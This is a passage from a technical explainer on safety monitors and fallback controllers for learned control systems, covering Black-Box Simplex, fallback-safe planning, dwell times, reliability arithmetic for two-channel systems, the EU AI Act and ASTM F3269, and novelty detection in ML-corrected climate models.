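Another of their experiments, in which they trained models to balance a pendulum upright using two learning algorithms, shows why the penalty matters. In one version, the software replaced every unrecoverable action with a safe one from the fallback, and the model learned only from the replacement. In the other, the model learned from its own action and the penalty. They then tested each model in 1,000 runs without help. The models trained only on safe actions proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, while those trained with penalties never did. Correcting a model's actions during training without penalizing it can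 therefore leave it unable to avoid the same mistakes.

After thousands of retraining updates in service, the model's weights are no longer the ones that passed the tests. The rover stays safe because its check and its fallback have not changed, but a fault that the check doesn't cover could get worse unnoticed. A more cautious approach is to collect the rejected actions, retrain a copy of the model, and put the copy into service only after it passes the tests.

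### Keeping a checked plan in reserve

The rules described so far require engineers to prove beforehand that the fallback is safe from every recoverable state. For complicated systems, there may be no practical way to do this. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking one particular plan at every step:

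1. The primary model proposes a command.
2. The fallback adds further commands to make a complete plan. The plan must end in a state where the system can remain safe indefinitely, such as a car parked at the roadside.
3. The software simulates the whole plan. If the system stays safe throughout, the new plan replaces the stored one. If not, the software keeps the stored plan.
4. The system carries out the next command in the stored plan.
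5. One step later, the procedure starts again.

Suppose a car's primary model proposes to accelerate. The fallback's plan is to accelerate for one step, then brake and pull over. If the simulation shows that the car would hit a lorry, the software rejects the plan. The car instead brakes, following the plan stored one step earlier, which already passed the check.

The system starts with a safe plan, and the software replaces it only with another safe one, so the system always has a safe plan to follow. Neither the primary model nor the fallback has to be correct, because the system uses the stored plan if the fallback produces a bad one or the simulation takes too long. This proof of safety does depend on the simulation, which has to represent the real system accurately or allow for its own errors.

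A system that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also proved that the primary model always stays in control if it proposes only recoverable commands, the fallback always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the check accepts every safe plan. In practice, fallbacks and checks don't fully meet these conditions, so the system sometimes rejects commands that would have been safe.

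In one simulation, 12 robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. The system used a stored plan ten times, and all the robots arrived without any two coming closer than 1.724 units. In a related test with seven robots, allowing for sensor errors or disturbances took only about 2 milliseconds of computing per check.

The second case study used simulated F-16 aircraft that flew towards the centre of a circle and would have collided there. The roles were unusual, because the primary controller was an ordinary autopilot and the fallback consisted of neural networks compressed from an early ACAS Xu table. The researchers adapted these networks, designed for two aircraft, to larger groups and compared their use with and without Black-Box Simplex. The required separation was 1,500 feet:

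| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Unsafe | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft on much longer detours. Black-Box Simplex intervened only as much as the 1,500-foot rule required. With 15 aircraft, it kept them half a foot farther apart than required. That margin is enough when the checking simulation matches the simulated world exactly, but real aircraft would need a larger one to allow for wind and measurement errors.

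Computing time could also be a problem. The software chose new commands every two seconds and simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time on a laptop. At that speed, a laptop simulating 15 aircraft one after another could cover only about seven seconds of flight for each before the next decision. Simulating further ahead would need faster software or several processors working at once.

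### Planning so that a fallback remains possible

Black-Box Simplex checks commands after the primary model proposes them, and it assumes that the software has an accurate estimate of the system's state. But if a drone navigates by camera and its vision model fails, it can't determine its position, and landing immediately may put it on a busy road.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, address this problem by changing the normal plan. Their method extends model predictive control (MPC), in which software repeatedly plans a short way ahead, carries out the first command and plans again. At every step, the software now makes two plans:

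- The normal plan pursues the task, such as reaching the delivery address.
- The fallback plan leads to a recovery set, meaning states in which the system can stay safe without the vision model. It uses only sensors that still work when the vision model fails, such as those that measure speed and tilt.

Both plans start with the same command. If a monitor detects a vision failure one step later, the drone is still on the fallback plan's course and can follow the rest of it. If the software cannot find a fallback plan for a proposed movement, it has to choose a different movement, even while everything is working.

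In one simulation, a drone had to cross a strip of ground that represented a road. A drone with an ordinary planner began looking for a way to land only after its vision had failed, and it crash-landed on the road. The drone with two plans slowed down before the road, while it could still land on the near side, and crossed only once it had found a plan for landing on the far side. Slowing down reduced its performance on every crossing, even when the vision worked.

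The second test used a realistic flight simulator. An aircraft used a vision model, trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings, to steer along a runway in rain, snow and darkness. It had to stay within six metres of the centre line, and its fallback was to brake. Engineers adjusted the monitor on 100 runs and tested the system on 900 others. With the monitor set for a 90 percent guarantee of safety, no aircraft left the runway. In over 80 percent of the runs in which the fallback stopped the aircraft, it would otherwise have failed, and in the rest the stop was unnecessary.

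The guarantee applies only if the weather in service resembles the weather in the 100 adjustment runs. Sinha and colleagues' system also never returns to normal operation after a fault. An aircraft on the ground can wait for help, but a system that has to keep working needs a rule for switching back.

### When the monitor is learned

Engineers can calculate a rover's recoverable states from its speed and brakes. This is much harder for a walking robot, because its foot may slip or grip from almost the same starting state, with opposite results. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a neural network to recognise recoverable states.

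Their robot is a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. The primary model makes it walk, and the fallback is a separate learned program that only keeps it balanced. The monitor predicts from 69 measurements whether the balancing program could return the robot to a steady standing position within three seconds. To train the monitor, the researchers ran the balancing program from many simulated states and recorded the results.

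Ordinary walking produces few near-falls, so another learned program pushed the simulated robot into unfamiliar states. The final monitor also estimates how unfamiliar a state is, and it switches to the balancing program if recovery looks doubtful or the state is too unfamiliar to judge.

Feng and colleagues tested the whole system with 4,096 simulated walks for each setting. They used both a healthy walking program and one degraded by heavy sensor noise and missing readings:

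| Walking program | Longest push | Falls without the monitor | Falls with the monitor | Walks in which the fallback took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Healthy | 0.3 seconds | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Degraded | None | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
| Degraded | 0.3 seconds | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

The monitor helped most when the walking program itself was the problem. It helped less against hard pushes, and no trigger can help if a single push takes the robot directly from a quiet state to an unrecoverable one. With the healthy program, the monitor predicted every fall. Under the hardest pushes, it predicted failure with high confidence an average of 0.58 seconds before the robot's torso hit the ground.

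By the time the monitor is this certain, the balancing program has probably already failed. But the robot makes 50 decisions a second, so 0.58 seconds might be enough for it to bend its knees or protect its head. The researchers suggest this kind of fallback to limit damage but did not test one. The 0.58 seconds is an average, so some falls leave less time.

Because the monitor is a neural network, there is no proof that its predictions are correct. In a harder test with stronger pushes, about 6 percent of the states it judged recoverable were not. The trigger uses a stricter threshold than that test did, which should reduce such misses but cannot rule them out. Feng and colleagues say they have not calibrated the predictions, so a score doesn't correspond to a known probability of falling. They demonstrated the monitor on a real robot but reported fall rates only from simulation.

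### Preventing rapid alternation

If the same threshold triggers both the switch to the fallback and the switch back, control can pass back and forth rapidly, which wears out machinery. With a threshold of 24.2°C, for example, the thermostat program cools the server hall to 24.1°C, the learned controller returns and lets it warm to 24.3°C, and the thermostat program takes over again.

Rapid switching can also make a system unstable even if each controller would keep it stable alone, as Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026) stress in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*. For example, a controller may let a car swing wide before bringing it back to the centre of the lane. If another controller takes over at the widest point and begins with a swing of its own, the car can move further out with each switch.

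Suppose the deviation *t* steps after either controller takes over is at most 3 × 0.8^*t* times what it was at the switch. The factor of 3 allows for an initial swing, and the limit then shrinks by 20 percent a step. If control changes at every step, the deviation can grow by a factor of 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 each time. If each controller stays in control for five steps, the factor is at most 3 × 0.8⁵ = 0.98, so the deviation shrinks from one switch to the next.

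Engineers call such a minimum stay a *dwell time*. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) proves that, with an initial factor *κ* and a factor *ρ* per step, the state stays within bounds if the dwell time is longer than ln *κ* / ln(1/*ρ*). This holds for any order of controllers the switching software proposes. In the example, the dwell time must be longer than 4.9 steps.

Chekan and colleagues calculate a separate dwell time for each pair of controllers, because the necessary stay also depends on which controller comes next. Their formula is:

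*τ* = (ln *r*₁ + ln *r*₂ − ln *α*) / (−ln(1 − *η*))

Every deviation has a long-run cost until the controller corrects it. Among deviations of the same size, *r*₁ is the ratio of the highest cost to the lowest under the present controller, and *r*₂ is the same ratio under the next controller. The present controller removes at least a fraction *η* of the remaining cost at each step. By the next switch, the expected squared deviation must fall to a fraction *α* of its earlier value, apart from an allowance for random disturbances. With *r*₁ = 4, *r*₂ = 2, *η* = 0.25 and *α* = 0.9, the formula gives 7.6, so the present controller must stay in use for eight steps.

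The formula applies both to switching from a learned controller to a fallback and to switching back. If engineers don't know how the system responds, an algorithm by Chekan and colleagues estimates the dwell times from data. It uses the fallback until it has enough data to certify the learned controller. The result covers only linear systems, in which doubling the deviation doubles the response, so it doesn't cover walking robots or aircraft in steep turns.

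A dwell time must never delay an emergency switch to the fallback. If the primary model has been in control for one step and outputs a command from which the system could not recover, the system cannot wait four more steps to switch. The minimum dwell time should therefore apply to the fallback, which has to stay in control longer to compensate for short periods under the primary model. In the example with factors of 3 and 0.8, one step under the primary model can multiply the deviation by 2.4, and nine steps under the fallback are enough to offset this.

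The usual alternative is to set separate thresholds for leaving and returning, which engineers call *hysteresis*. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) shows that a sufficient gap between the thresholds also guarantees a minimum time between switches, because the system needs time to cross the gap. Suppose the thermostat program takes over at 24.2°C and the learned controller returns at 23.2°C. If the air never warms or cools faster than 0.5°C per minute, crossing this gap takes at least two minutes. But sensor errors can account for 0.6°C of the measured change, so the guaranteed time is only 0.8 minutes. Guaranteeing five minutes would require a gap of 3.1°C, so a timer is more practical.

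The dwell time should also be long enough for the effect of one switch to appear in the measurements before the software decides on the next. In *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026), which applies this to software agents that manage a mobile network, the researchers estimated the delay from a decision to its measured effect at about 7 seconds and set the dwell time to 8. Their test software will not start unless the dwell time is longer than the estimated delay. In the server hall, the thermostat program needs four minutes to halt the temperature rise and the next reading may take another minute, so the dwell time should be more than five minutes.

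Staying longer in the fallback reduces performance. In the microgrid, Damare and colleagues returned control to the learned controller only when the check was unlikely to trigger within a chosen number of steps. Raising this number from 2 to 3 and then 4 increased the average time in fallback from 8 steps to 13 and 18, though even 18 steps last less than 0.06 seconds in this system. The longer stays also provided more retraining. Afterwards, the controllers trained with settings of 3 and 4 no longer failed from any of the difficult starting states, but the one trained with 2 still failed from some.

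Neither remedy helps if the primary model has a lasting fault. A controller with a broken sensor may return after every dwell time and fail again within minutes. Engineers can limit these returns, for instance by staying on the fallback after three switches in an hour until a person finds the cause.

### The handover in Google's data centres

The cooling system that Gamble and Gao described in 2018 is an early industrial example of a handover from a learned controller to hand-written rules. The system switched automatically when the controller violated a constraint. Operators could also leave AI control at any time, and their commands overrode the controller's. The system transferred control gradually to prevent sudden changes. For example, if the learned controller is running the fans at 40 percent and the hand-written rules call for 90, the software can raise the speed in stages. Engineers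 have to allow for the time this takes when they calculate the trigger for switching.

Google had also introduced the learned system in stages. From 2016 it only made recommendations, which operators vetted and carried out themselves. When it later took direct control, the engineers restricted it to a narrower operating range than the plant allowed, accepting smaller energy savings. Average savings still grew from 12 percent at the launch of direct control to around 30 percent nine months later, as the system collected more data. Gamble and Gao expected to widen the range as the technology matured. They did not report how often the system had handed control back to the rules, so their account shows that such a handover was practical in industry but not how well it worked under real faults.

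## Estimating the reliability of the whole system

Estimating the safety of a system with a fallback requires knowing how often the system switches to it. The fallback can fail too, so every switch carries some risk, even one triggered by a false alarm.

### Adding up the failures

The system fails if the check misses a dangerous output, or if the check rejects an output and the fallback then fails. For a single decision, the probability of failure is:

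*P* = *pm* + [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*] × *q*

The symbols are:

- *p*, the share of decisions in which the primary model's output is dangerous
- *m*, the miss rate, meaning the share of dangerous outputs that the check passes
- *f*, the false alarm rate, meaning the share of acceptable outputs that the check rejects
- *q*, the share of switches after which the fallback fails

The expression in square brackets is the share of decisions that lead to a switch, after either a real alarm or a false one.

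Suppose the primary model gives a dangerous output once in 10,000 decisions, the check catches 95 percent of these outputs, and the fallback fails once in 1,000 switches. In 10 million decisions, engineers should expect:

| | 1% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real alarms | 950 | 950 |
| False alarms | 99,990 | 999,900 |
| Failures from missed outputs | 50 | 50 |
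| Failures of the fallback after real alarms | 1 | 1 |
| Failures of the fallback after false alarms | 100 | 1,000 |
| All failures | 151 | 1,051 |

If the check rejects 1 percent of acceptable outputs, the system fails about 1.5 times in 100,000 decisions, compared with 10 times for the primary model alone. Acceptable outputs outnumber dangerous ones by almost 10,000 to one, so fewer than 1 percent of the alarms are real, and false alarms lead to two thirds of the failures. Above a false alarm rate of about 9.5 percent, the system is less safe than the primary model alone. At 10 percent, it fails 10.5 times in 100,000 decisions.

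Engineers can use the formula to decide what to improve. A check that caught 99 percent of dangerous outputs would reduce the total from 151 failures to 111, while a fallback that failed only once in 10,000 switches would reduce it from 151 to 60.

To estimate the system's reliability, engineers need to measure the check's miss rate on dangerous outputs that the primary model actually produces. If they insert artificial errors instead, such as pedestrians moving at 90 metres per second, the check may catch all of them and still miss most of the real errors.

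The fallback's failure rate can be misleading too. More than 99 percent of the alarms in the example are false, so a rate measured over all switches mostly reflects how the fallback performs in ordinary situations. Real alarms may be more common in difficult conditions, such as heavy rain, which can also make the fallback fail. If it fails after one real alarm in ten, the total rises from 151 to 245. Engineers should measure this rate separately for real alarms.

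The formula also assumes that the switch always works, that a failure of the fallback does as much harm as a faulty output the check misses, and that operating conditions match test conditions. The fallback's failure rate has to cover the whole period until the primary model returns, not just the first decision.

### Why multiplying failure rates is usually wrong

Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 cases will usually fail together more often than once in a million cases, which is the rate expected if their failures were independent. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains that this happens because some cases are harder than others. When one program fails, the case is more likely to be a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

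Suppose that 1 percent of cases are hard, and that each program fails in a tenth of the hard cases and in none of the easy ones. Each program then fails once in 1,000 cases overall. Even if their failures among the hard cases are unrelated, both fail in 1% × 10% × 10% of all cases, which is once in 10,000. This is 100 times as often as multiplying the overall rates would suggest. The general formula is:

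*P*(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + Cov(*θ*₁, *θ*₂)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two programs' overall failure rates, and *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are their probabilities of failing in a particular case. The covariance of *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both programs, but engineers rarely know its value.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared the results with those of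 a thoroughly tested reference program.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed at once in two of those. If the failures had been independent, more than one program would have failed in only about 127 cases. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

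The published counts also show how much a second program helps. On average, a single program failed in 702 of the million cases and a pair failed together in 13, so adding a second program made failures about 54 times rarer, a large improvement. Multiplying the individual failure rates, which assumes that programs fail independently, would have predicted only 0.4 joint failures, an improvement 36 times larger.

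Several students made the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed in every case where the second did. The shared faults occurred in programs from both universities, so similar teaching does not explain them.

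The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs. Some supporters of the method criticised the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of making inaccurate statements about it. Still, one clear counterexample is enough to show that developing programs separately does not guarantee that they will fail independently.

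The question matters again because language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with this. If one language model writes all the versions, they may share more mistakes than programs written by 27 different students, just as successive versions of a learned model can fail on the same kinds of input.

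### When one part may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby describe a special case in which multiplication is justified. It grew out of Littlewood's or Rushby's involvement in assessing Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. The main system was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might be able to argue that its design has no faults.

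Littlewood and Rushby call such a backup "possibly perfect". A perfect part never fails in a way that matters for safety, however long it is in use. If *A* is the probability that the complex part fails on a demand, and *B* is the probability that the simple part is not perfect, the system fails on at most *A* × *B* of demands. The argument has four steps:

1. If the simple part is perfect, the system cannot fail, because either part can shut down the reactor.
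2. If the simple part is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever the complex part does.
3. The system can then fail only if the complex part fails on this demand and the simple part is imperfect.
4. Whether the simple part is perfect does not change from one demand to the next. A failure of the complex part on a hard demand therefore gives no information about it, and engineers may multiply the two probabilities.

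For example, suppose the complex part fails once in 1,000 demands and the simple part has a 99 percent chance of being perfect. The system then fails at most once in 100,000 demands. The 1 percent is the probability that the simple part has any dangerous fault, even one that would rarely cause a failure, and not the rate at which the simple part fails.

The two parts can still share a faulty sensor or a mistaken requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add the probability of a common-cause failure, *C*, which makes the total about *C* + *A* × *B*. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for *C*, so the total in the example is 2 in 100,000. If engineers improved both *A* and *B* to 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be slightly above 1 in 100,000. At that point, looking for what the parts have in common is more useful than improving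 either one further.

An assessor's doubts about the two parts can also be linked. If the complex part fails in a test because its developers misunderstood the requirements, the assessor may lose confidence in the simple part too. Littlewood and Rushby include such doubts in *C*. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) extends the analysis by allowing assessors to multiply the two claimed bounds if they also add the doubts. An assessor who is 95 percent sure that *A* is below 1 in 10,000, and 90 percent sure of the same for *B*, can be 85 percent sure that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands.

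An incident in February 2005 shows how one mistaken idea can defeat several safeguards. An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines despite having plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers controlled the pumps that moved fuel between tanks. The aircraft selected the computer it rated as healthier, but a fault stopped that computer's commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system suppressed its alarms unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think designers probably added this condition to prevent false alarms. They trace both problems to a flawed way of judging whether the control computers were healthy.

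### Checks that miss errors or raise false alarms

At Sizewell B, either system can shut down the reactor. A plausibility check has a different job, because the primary model does all the work and the check can only raise an alarm. Littlewood and Rushby give separate limits for the two ways in which this arrangement can go wrong:

rate of undetected failures ≤ *M*₁ + *F* × *B*₁

rate of false alarms ≤ *M*₂ + *R* × *B*₂

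*F* is the failure rate of the primary model, and *B*₁ is the probability that the check can miss a failure. *B*₂ is the probability that the check can raise a false alarm, and *R* is how often it would do so if it can. *M*₁ and *M*₂ cover failures caused by anything the model and the check share, such as a sensor. Engineers find the total risk by multiplying each rate by the harm such a failure can cause and adding the results.

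If *B*₁ is 1 in 1,000, the check removes almost all undetected failures except those with a shared cause. False alarms are harder to control because a better primary model does not make them rarer. If a false alarm could be very dangerous, *B*₂ might have to be as low as 1 in a million. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that testing could relax this requirement to about 1 in 1,000 by showing that *R* would be low even if the check were imperfect. Engineers can also choose a milder response to an alarm, such as warning the pilots instead of shutting something down.

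These limits do not cover failures of the fallback after a real alarm, because Littlewood and Rushby assume that a larger system replaces the lost function. Engineers using a single fallback must add that risk, as in the formula at the start of this section.

Aviation guidelines already allow a similar division of effort. According to Littlewood and Rushby, a system can meet level A, the strictest development level, if its monitor meets level A, even if the complex part it monitors meets only level C.

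### Whether an environment model can be perfect

The check in the earlier example misses 5 percent of dangerous outputs, so it is certainly imperfect. *B*₁ is therefore 1, and the limit on undetected failures is no lower than the failure rate of the primary model alone. The check still helps, but engineers have to measure how much, because they cannot use the argument about perfection.

A check's code may be only a few lines long, so engineers may be able to prove that it applies its rule correctly. But the rule is a claim about the world, and it can be false or incomplete even if the code is correct.

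In May 1997, software on American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as a sign that a data connection had failed. The aircraft had stalled and was in fact rolling that fast. Working as specified, the check rejected the correct readings and triggered a reset, and the main instrument displays went blank while the pilots were trying to recover.

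Littlewood and Rushby conclude that such rules should be judged by their reliability rather than by whether they are perfect, because a rule may fit the world well in some situations and badly in others. They would not have used this kind of monitor on Flight 903, because the rule was a poor indicator of a failed connection and a false alarm was very dangerous.

In the example with 10 million decisions, suppose 950 of the 1,000 dangerous outputs break the rule and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the code contains a fault. Even if a fault would make the check miss all 950, proving the code correct would prevent only about one expected failure. The other 50 obey the rule, so the check would miss them even with perfect code. Most of the remaining work is therefore in finding better rules.

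Some checks are much closer to perfect. Sha's sorting test checks exactly the property that matters. A physical limit such as the ten-degree rule should rarely reject a correct forecast if its assumptions hold, so engineers may be able to make a strong claim about its false alarm rate, but not about how often it misses incorrect forecasts.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose an engineer claims that a system fails less than once in 10,000 decisions. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the probability of *n* decisions without a failure would be 0.9999^*n*. This falls below 5 percent after about 30,000 decisions, so 30,000 trials without a failure support the claim with 95 percent confidence. In general, the number needed is about 3 divided by the claimed rate, or 4.6 divided by the rate for 99 percent confidence:

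| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence | Failure-free trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1.5 in 100,000 | 200,000 | 307,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

A single failure during testing increases the number of tests needed. For a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, with 95 percent confidence, the number rises from 30,000 to about 47,000.

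Small test sets can be misleading. The programs written by Knight and Leveson's students had to pass 200 tests, which supports only a claim that a program's failure rate is below about 1.5 percent. The worst program failed in nearly 1 percent of cases, and a program with that failure rate has a 14 percent chance of passing all 200 tests.

The trials must include situations with the same frequencies as in real operation, and someone must be able to tell whether each result was correct. Littlewood and Rushby consider such testing feasible for failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000. The most critical aircraft functions must fail less than once in a billion hours, and 3 billion hours is more than 340,000 years. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot establish rates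 this low. They added that experiments also cannot justify assuming that separate programs fail independently at this level, so combining several programs does not avoid the problem.

Testing the parts separately can require fewer trials. Showing that the fallback fails less than once in 1,000 switches takes 3,000 switches without a failure, and engineers can trigger these deliberately. Measuring the miss rate, the share of dangerous outputs that the check fails to catch, is harder because collecting even 200 dangerous outputs takes about two million decisions. If the check catches 190 of the 200, the measured miss rate is 5 percent, but the true rate could be as high as about 8 percent at 95 percent confidence.

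*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives an example with a stricter requirement. A detector catches 85 of about 200 dangerous failures, or 42 percent. To be 99.99 percent confident, engineers can claim only that it catches about 30 percent.

Retraining the primary model can change how often it makes dangerous errors and what kind they are. Engineers then have to measure the check's miss rate again, even if the check itself has not changed.

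### What else an assessor should ask for

Trial results are little help in identifying shared causes of failure, so an assessor should also check which sensors, data and requirements the parts have in common. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the safety standard IEC 61508 requires sufficient independence between a learned component and its monitor. Engineers must analyse failures with a common cause and failures that spread from one part to the other. They can then treat the learned component as unrelated to safety, but the monitor must meet the safety level originally assigned to that component.

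An assessor should also ask for:

- every known dangerous output that the check missed, and how engineers looked for them
- tests of the fallback in situations where real alarms occurred
- proof, or exhaustive tests, that the check's code and the switch work as specified
- recent measurements showing that the environment model still fits the surroundings

The last request matters because sensors wear out and surroundings change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists an outdated monitor and evidence of missed failures among the problems that can undermine a safety argument.

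### The EU AI Act and the ASTM standard

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, redundancy may provide this robustness and may include backup or fail-safe plans. A fallback is therefore permitted but not required. The article does not mention plausibility checks or set a maximum failure rate, but it requires providers to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

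These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. In civil aviation they apply only indirectly, because the Commission must take them into account when it adopts aviation rules.

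The aviation standard ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is much more specific. It was written mainly for unmanned aircraft, and ASTM still lists the 2021 edition as active. It covers systems in which a monitor can switch from a complex function, such as a learned model, to a recovery function. One of its examples is the ground collision avoidance system on F-16 fighters, in which the pilot has the role of the complex function.

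Designers who follow the standard must develop the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to the level of assurance set by a safety assessment. They must also account for every delay between a sensor reading and the end of the recovery. The system may operate only in situations where both a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can deal with it.

The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Setting an acceptable false alarm rate is only a recommendation, although false alarms lead to two thirds of the failures in the example above.

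## Setting how readily the check raises an alarm

Most checks have a threshold that engineers can adjust. A stricter threshold catches more dangerous outputs but also rejects more acceptable ones. As the earlier calculation of failures showed, these false alarms can do more harm than misses. Testing every setting on a real car or aircraft would be dangerous, but climate researchers have been able to test the full range, from never using the fallback to always using it, because a failed climate simulation harms nobody.

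### How a small correction can ruin a simulation

A climate model divides the atmosphere into columns of air and calculates how the temperature, humidity and wind in each column change from one time step to the next. A model with columns 3 kilometres wide can represent individual storms, but it needs too much computing to run for more than a year or two. *Machine-learned climate model corrections from a global storm-resolving model* (Kwa, Clark and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a coarse model with 13,824 columns, each about 200 kilometres wide and divided into 79 levels. A thunderstorm is much smaller than one of these columns, so the model approximates its effects with simplified formulas, which cause errors.

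The researchers trained a neural network to correct these errors. They ran the coarse model while continually pulling it towards the results of a year-long fine simulation. If a column was at 10°C and the fine simulation had 13°C there, the pull was three degrees over three hours, or one degree per hour. The network learned to predict the pull from the state of the column. The coarse model could then run without the fine simulation, with the network's prediction added at every step.

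Kwa and colleagues reduced errors in land temperature by 6 to 25 percent and in rainfall over land by 9 to 25 percent. But accuracy over a single step did not guarantee a good simulation, because each corrected state is the input for the next step. A small error makes the next input slightly unfamiliar, which can cause a larger error, and the errors can keep growing until the values are so extreme that the program crashes. When the researchers also corrected the winds, temperature errors grew quickly within the first week, and the simulation eventually became unstable.

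An existing limit kept the network from heating or cooling the air by more than 0.002 degrees per second, about three times the largest correction in the training data. This still allows 7.2 degrees per hour, so the limit blocks absurdly large corrections but not a slow drift.

### Switching the correction off in individual columns

Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*, added a check that switches the correction off wherever a column looks unlike the training data. The physical model then continues alone in that column, so it serves as the fallback. For column *i*, the equation is:

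d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *f*ᵢ(*X*, *t*) + *η*(*x*ᵢ) *g*(*x*ᵢ, *q*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the state of the column, *X* is the state of the whole atmosphere, and *f*ᵢ is the change the physical model calculates. The learned correction *g* also uses *q*ᵢ, the column's latitude, surface height and incoming sunlight. The detector *η* is 1 if the column looks familiar and 0 otherwise. Setting *η* to 0 everywhere gives the physical model alone, and setting it to 1 everywhere applies the correction without a check.

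The researchers compared two kinds of detector. The simpler one, a bounding box, records the lowest and highest temperature at each of the 79 levels in the training data, and rejects a column if any level is outside its range. The other is a one-class support vector machine, a standard method for learning the shape of a set of data. It scores a column by its similarity to selected training columns:

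score = Σ *α*ⱼ exp(−*γ* ‖*x* − *x*ⱼ‖²)

Each *x*ⱼ is a stored training column, and *α*ⱼ is its weight. The similarity falls as the two columns get farther apart, and *γ* controls how quickly. The detector rejects a column whose score is below a cutoff, which Sanford and colleagues first set to the lowest score of any training column.

The second, fitted detector can recognise unfamiliar combinations of values. Suppose the training data contain ground temperatures from −40 to 45°C, and temperatures from −50 to 0°C at a height of five kilometres. A column with 40°C at the ground and −45°C at five kilometres is inside both ranges, so the box accepts it. The fitted detector would reject it if the training data contained such cold air only above cold ground.

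Both detectors take their limits from the training data and test whether new inputs resemble that data. They are not environment models in the sense used so far, because nobody wrote down what the atmosphere can do. The box would reject a physically possible record heatwave if it was hotter than anything in the training year.

Sanford and colleagues simulated a year with each version. They averaged the results over the year and compared them with the fine simulation, column by column. The temperatures are for a height of about 1.5 kilometres, with errors in kelvins (K), which are the same size as degrees Celsius:

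| Version | Columns without the correction | Temperature error (K) | Rainfall error (mm per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical model alone | 100% | 2.09 | 1.78 |
| Correction without winds | 0% | 1.86 | 1.43 |
| Correction without winds, fitted detector | 2.5% | 1.97 | 1.49 |
| Correction with winds | 0% | 2.43, crashed after 38 days | 3.39 |
| Correction with winds, bounding box | 35.7% | 5.15 | 3.57 |
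| Correction with winds, fitted detector (temperature) | 40.0% | 1.58 | 1.40 |
| Correction with winds, fitted detector (temperature and humidity) | 50.7% | 1.53 | 1.24 |

The best version used the fallback in about half of all columns and was more accurate than the physical model alone or any version without a check. The detector slightly increased both errors in the table for the correction without winds, which was already stable.

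### Why the bounding box did worse than no learning

The box and the fitted temperature detector switched the correction off about equally often, in 35.7 and 40.0 percent of columns, but the temperature error was more than three times as large with the box. The share of decisions sent to the fallback is therefore a poor measure of how good a check is. A check's quality also depends on which decisions it sends there and how early it acts.

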